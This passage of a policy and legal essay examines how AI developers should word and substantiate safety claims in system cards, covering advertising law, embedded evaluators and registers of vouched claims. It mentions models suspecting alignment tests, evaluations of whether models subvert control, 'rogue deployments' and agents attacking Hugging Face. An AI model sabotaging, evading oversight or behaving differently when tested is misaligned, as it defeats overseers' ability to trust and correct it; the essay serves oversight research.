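If M's developer uses its verdict to sell M, it also needs the evidence before it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims in advertising. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises a particular level of evidence needs at least that much. A developer that advertises "Our tests show that M can't carry out sabotage" therefore needs tests capable of showing it, which makes D (the tests reflect real use) a legal problem as well as a technical one.

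The FTC can challenge a claim for lack of evidence without proving it false, but private plaintiffs in California usually can't. A state appeals court held in 2003 that they must show an advertisement is actually false or misleading, and that only public prosecutors can demand the evidence behind it. In New York, individuals can sue over deceptive practices, but only the Attorney General can pursue unfair or abusive ones, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act*. All three state AI laws leave other legal duties intact, so a customer who can't sue under the RAISE Act might still use New York's general deception law.

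No court has settled whether a system card is advertising. The argument that it is becomes stronger if the developer's sales staff quote it to customers. A developer might reply that the card is a contribution to science. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court held that conclusions in a scientific article about a genuinely disputed question couldn't support a false-advertising claim if the article accurately described its data and methods. Unlike most system cards, that article had been peer reviewed. Even if the protection extended to system cards, it would favour developers that disclose how they reached their conclusions.

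### Three ways to call M low risk

M's developer might publish any of three short verdicts. The table applies the reasoning in *Omnicare* to each, assuming courts would extend it to system cards.

| Sentence | What a reader could fairly assume | Facts that could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | The company has established this | Its own analysis put the risk higher, or it couldn't vouch for D |
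| "We believe the risk is low" | The company holds this view after a serious assessment | Its executives didn't believe it, nobody had tested A (no ability) properly, or most of its specialists rejected D |
| "We believe the risk is low, but have not verified claim B" | The company checked the other important claims, and its verdict doesn't depend on B | It had evidence against B, its verdict needed B, or it hadn't verified A or D either |

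A court might treat "the risk is low" as an opinion, even though it is phrased as a fact, because nobody can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe the way they can measure a television's resolution. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that the risk had been high, just as winning a lottery doesn't prove that the odds were good. A lawsuit would therefore probably depend on the developer's grounds for the claim, whether or not it wrote "we believe". Leaving out those words still gives up an easy defence and makes the developer sound more certain than it is.

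If the developer says "we believe the risk is low", it is harder to tell whether it can stay silent about the dispute over B. If A, C and D support the verdict without B, silence is probably acceptable, because the dispute doesn't undermine the reasons for the verdict. If the verdict needs B, silence looks more like ignoring a lawyer's contrary advice. So a claim that the verdict depends on is likely to be material in the legal sense too, although no court has considered the point.

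The surrounding text can change this answer. If the same card reports that a search found no harmful aims, as the evasive statement about M did, leaving out the dispute could make the verdict misleading.

"We believe the risk is low, but have not verified claim B" can mislead in ways that the shorter sentences can't, even though it looks the safest of the three. "Not verified" is a mild phrase for a claim that two internal teams dispute, and it would be plainly misleading if the company had found evidence that B was false. Naming only B also suggests that the developer verified everything else that matters. M's developer hadn't checked C, so it would have to mention C as well. The longer bounded statement for M avoids these problems.

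### A disclosed doubt is also a record

A developer's lawyers might object that any such sentence proves the developer knew of a weakness. Suppose M turns out to have harmful aims and helps shut down a hospital network. Patients sue for negligence, and their lawyer reads out "have not verified claim B". This would help show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. The disclosure would also give the developer little protection, since the patients had probably never read the card, and a warning doesn't replace reasonable care to prevent the danger.

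But the specialists who disagree about B have presumably written to each other about it, and people who sue can usually demand relevant internal documents. All three state laws also require a developer that redacts a published report to keep the unredacted information for five years. If M's developer leaves the dispute out of its card, a jury may eventually see both the dispute and the decision to omit it.

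A developer also takes a risk if it never looks for harmful aims in its model. It will have no awkward memos on the subject, but its opinion can still mislead readers if they would expect it to have looked. It would also find it harder to show that its statement was reasonable.

Disclosing the limit should therefore help a developer accused of misleading people, but may hurt one accused of releasing a dangerous model. The developer can reduce this disadvantage by recording, before the release, why it thought the conclusion held without B and who checked this. The record would also be useful evidence of good faith and reasonableness under the state laws. The worst record is probably a bare admission that nobody verified B, because it shows that the developer knew about the problem without explaining why it went ahead.

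## Would developers publish such statements?

Some developers would probably publish such a statement if it covered only a few claims. There seems to be no published survey or interview of developers on this question, so any forecast has to rest on what companies have done in similar situations and what they stand to lose.

### What developers have said

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a survey of companies on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices. Five of the nine companies it grades answered. In an earlier round, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings readers see.

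OpenAI came closer to the idea of a bounded statement in May 2026, when its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended that outside evaluators state which claim a test was meant to support. The playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model can do something when the test draws out its best performance, that one model outperforms another under the same conditions, and that safeguards withstand a particular sort of attack. It also lists the evidence a report should give for each. For example, if a model's score is still rising when the evaluator's budget runs out, the report should call the score a lower bound.

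An evaluator could report on M's claim A (no ability to commit sabotage) in this way, but not on B (no harmful aims). OpenAI says it isn't trying to settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which are the claims that most need a label. The advice is also for other people's reports, not for OpenAI's own verdicts.

Still, OpenAI has published a reassuring result alongside a reason to doubt it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its deployment, and the model answered correctly anyway. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI reported both findings and said the second was a reason not to read too much into the first.

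### What they have let outsiders publish

Companies tolerate considerable public criticism when outsiders write it. Anthropic gave METR confidential material for reviews that called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In the first review, METR tried to mark wherever confidential evidence had informed its conclusions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all cooperated with METR's Frontier Risk Report. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments".

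Anthropic has also published limited criticism of itself. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released in April for Claude Mythos Preview, discloses errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". It had not measured how well its screening of training environments worked, and it gave less weight than before to the argument that a new model will resemble its well-behaved predecessors. The update also includes a section on observations that could change the assessment.

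These admissions contain much of what a claim register needs, but they are scattered over dozens of pages. A company that already writes them is unlikely to object in principle to collecting them in a table.

For the April report, Anthropic also planned to ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires external reviewers to state any disagreement with Anthropic's key claims, but the company has no matching duty to name the claims it doubts.

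### How far companies have kept their pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

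Anthropic had begun to keep the pledge by 15 October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the six-person METR team has company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's earlier reviews but has no veto over this team's risk analysis, though it can still redact evidence.

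Anthropic had first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

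OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay.

| Evaluator | What it assesses | Main terms |
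|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team; no veto over publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Approved employees only; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Access to records and model versions from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
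| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On-site work, with findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI hasn't yet given its evaluators what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI is backing away from the stronger promise (*OpenAI Somewhat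 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

Access to staff matters because M's developer would have learned about the dispute over B from its own specialists, and an outsider who can talk only to approved people might never hear of it. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees who, the company said, had mishandled sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who are afraid to speak won't volunteer that they think a claim is weak.

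### OpenAI's arrangement for individual claims

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI comes closer to claim-by-claim vouching than anything either company has announced for its own documents. Apollo will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
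- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three claims resemble B. The fourth has a role like that of D, the claim that the tests reflect real use, because finding no subversion means little if nobody could have detected it. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless Apollo establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has therefore agreed to a procedure in which it either vouches for a particular statement or lets Apollo tell readers that it declined.

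This only applies to facts that come up in conversations with staff, and Apollo has to ask first. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees and limits access to agreed claims, models and periods. Nobody yet knows how often OpenAI will decline to attest, but its lawyers have presumably accepted that the company can withstand publicly refusing to vouch for one statement.

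### Safety cases for training, and the White House accord

OpenAI proposed in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and defines them as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

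By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. A safety case is an argument and has to contain claims, so somebody at OpenAI will have to write them down. But a company can meet the definition of a safety case with an argument that it never publishes, or with one that presents every claim in the same confident tone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A register of which claims the company vouches for would give both groups specific statements to question.

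The voluntary White House accord that several AI companies signed on 29 September is less specific. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could meet either description by hiring a firm to check its controls, without telling readers which safety claims it vouches for.

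### Why a developer might refuse

Confidentiality is the most respectable reason for not publishing these statements. Anthropic redacts text that could help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Both reasons can justify withholding evidence, but they usually don't justify withholding a label that shows whether the company vouches for a claim. Saying "we don't vouch for this claim" reveals nothing about how the company trained its model. Security claims are an exception, because an "unchecked" label on a safeguard helps attackers decide where to start.

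Developers also have reason to fear being quoted. The terms of Apollo's access became public because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain them, and critics used those terms to argue that OpenAI had broken its promise. A company with vaguer terms might have faced less criticism. M's developer could expect the headline "AI firm won't vouch that its model has no harmful aims", which would be accurate but would leave out why the verdict doesn't depend on B.

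Deadlines may matter less than companies think. Khuu and colleagues extracted 74 claims from OpenAI's GPT-5 card. If three specialists each spent half an hour labelling every claim, the work would take 111 hours in total, or about three weeks of one person's time. OpenAI already accepts that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Settling the dispute over B could take months, but a developer can label B "disputed" without settling it, provided the conclusion holds without B.

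Developers might find the limits in a register's last column harder to accept. A company that promises to withdraw its verdict when a measurement passes 20 per cent gives up some freedom, which companies have so far been reluctant to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions.

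### Would a jury punish a disclosed doubt?

Lawyers will worry most about liability. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's Attorney General said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit may not want to publish a table of its doubts.

Some auditors had a similar fear, that disclosing critical audit matters would help people sue them, and accounting researchers have studied it with mock juries. In 2016 Kelsey Brasel, Marcus Doxey, Jonathan Grenier and Andrew Reffett reported an experiment in which participants judged an auditor who had missed a misstatement, with the researchers varying what the audit report had disclosed. When the report had flagged the relevant area, jurors thought investors had been warned and held the auditor less liable, but only for misstatements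 that would otherwise have been hard to foresee.

In an experiment the same year, however, Christine Gimbar, Bowe Hansen and Michael Ozlanski found that disclosing critical audit matters increased the auditor's liability when the accounting rule at issue was precise. Following a precise rule normally gives auditors some protection from liability, and the disclosure seemed to weaken that protection.

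M's developer can't defend itself by pointing to a precise rule, so the first experiment is probably the better guide. But a warning would help the developer mainly against customers who ignored it, for example by breaking condition C, and not against injured outsiders such as hospital patients. Jurors may also be harder on a company that built a dangerous product than on an accountant who failed to spot somebody else's fraud. The experiments give a reason to doubt that disclosure always increases liability, but they don't guarantee that it won't for a given developer.

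### Rivals who say nothing

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of a simple economic argument that competition should encourage disclosure. Suppose five developers each have a safety case that depends on five claims, and they can vouch for one, two, three, four and five of those claims respectively. If nobody publishes anything, customers assume that each developer can vouch for the average, three. The developers with four and five do better by publishing. Customers then expect an average of two from the silent developers, so the developer with three publishes, followed by the one with two. The last developer stays silent, and customers can guess that it can vouch for only one claim.

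The argument depends on customers being able to check what companies disclose and treating silence as bad news. Neither condition holds well here. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people withheld unfavourable information, and that those relying on them weren't suspicious enough of the silence. A developer can also choose how many claims to call load-bearing, so it might be able to vouch for "five out of five" only because it left out a sixth.

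The latest ratings show that disclosure is uneven across companies. In July 2026, a Future of Life Institute panel of seven experts graded nine companies on information sharing. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. The grades cover practices such as publishing system prompts, reporting incidents and signing voluntary commitments. A company that doesn't disclose these basics is unlikely to publish a register, and even one with a good grade may not let readers tell which safety claims it vouches for.

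OpenAI has complained about this sort of unevenness. It says that pausing the training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company has an interest in describing its pause as a sacrifice, but common standards would remove some of the disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If that body required status labels, the three companies could adopt them together, though Mistral and DeepSeek might still publish nothing.

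### How much would an auditor have to see?

Readers can rely on a label only as far as someone can check it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit can establish. The levels don't depend on how risky the model is, so a dangerous model can have a high-level audit.

They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, but they want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company.

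AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at these levels would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine the full range of its systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything material. Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors could interview staff and have access to the model's internals, its training processes, and the company's records of governance and computing power allocation.

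For M's register, an auditor at AAL-1 could check whether the conclusion follows from the claims that the developer says it vouches for. The auditor would need the interviews and internal records of AAL-2 to confirm that two internal teams disagree about B and that nobody has softened "disputed" to "unchecked". METR's new access at Anthropic may allow that kind of check. OpenAI's evaluators would find it harder because they lack access to Slack and are limited to a list of approved employees. Nobody can yet offer AAL-4's assurance that the company isn't hiding a sixth claim.

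### Three versions of the register

Anthropic and OpenAI would probably accept a private register that only reviewers see. Anthropic already answered a checklist of critical assumptions for METR in 2025, and Apollo is about to test four agreed claims at OpenAI. A private register lets the developer keep its secrets and avoid headlines about harmful aims, and the reviewer can still ask about every weak entry. Developers are also more likely to mark an entry "disputed" if journalists won't read it.

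But readers would have to trust the reviewer. Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough to deserve that trust, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The reviewer could make the private register more useful by publishing how many claims the conclusion depends on, how many of those the developer vouches for, and whether the reviewer agrees that the conclusion holds without the rest.

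Publicly labeling only the claims a verdict depends on would be a bigger step, but a realistic one for Anthropic. In its November update on Mythos 5.2, the company already went through numbered claims and identified the weaker ones. M's developer would publish three entries, for A, C and D, and a sentence explaining that its verdict doesn't depend on B. Readers would see the few claims that matter, and the developer's lawyers would check three entries instead of several hundred.

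The developer would still have an incentive to decide that nothing depends on an embarrassing claim, so a reviewer who has seen the full register should confirm the selection. Nothing would stop a company from abandoning the labels when they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI has an interest in shared standards, so it might agree to public labels if its rivals did. The companies graded D or F probably wouldn't agree unless the law required it.

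A full public register would let outsiders check the claims more thoroughly than any private reviewer has time to, and someone might notice a circular argument or an out-of-date label. It would also be the hardest version for a company to tailor, because readers could compare releases and see which claims had been dropped. But it would be long, attackers could use parts of it, and rivals, journalists and plaintiffs could read every disputed entry. A cautious company might respond by moving its candid discussions elsewhere, which would make the public register less honest than the private one.

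No developer has done anything close to this, and none is likely to volunteer while its competitors publish less. Developers might agree more readily to delayed publication. A developer could give reviewers the full register at release and publish it a year later, when rivals would learn little from it and the safeguards it described might no longer be in use.
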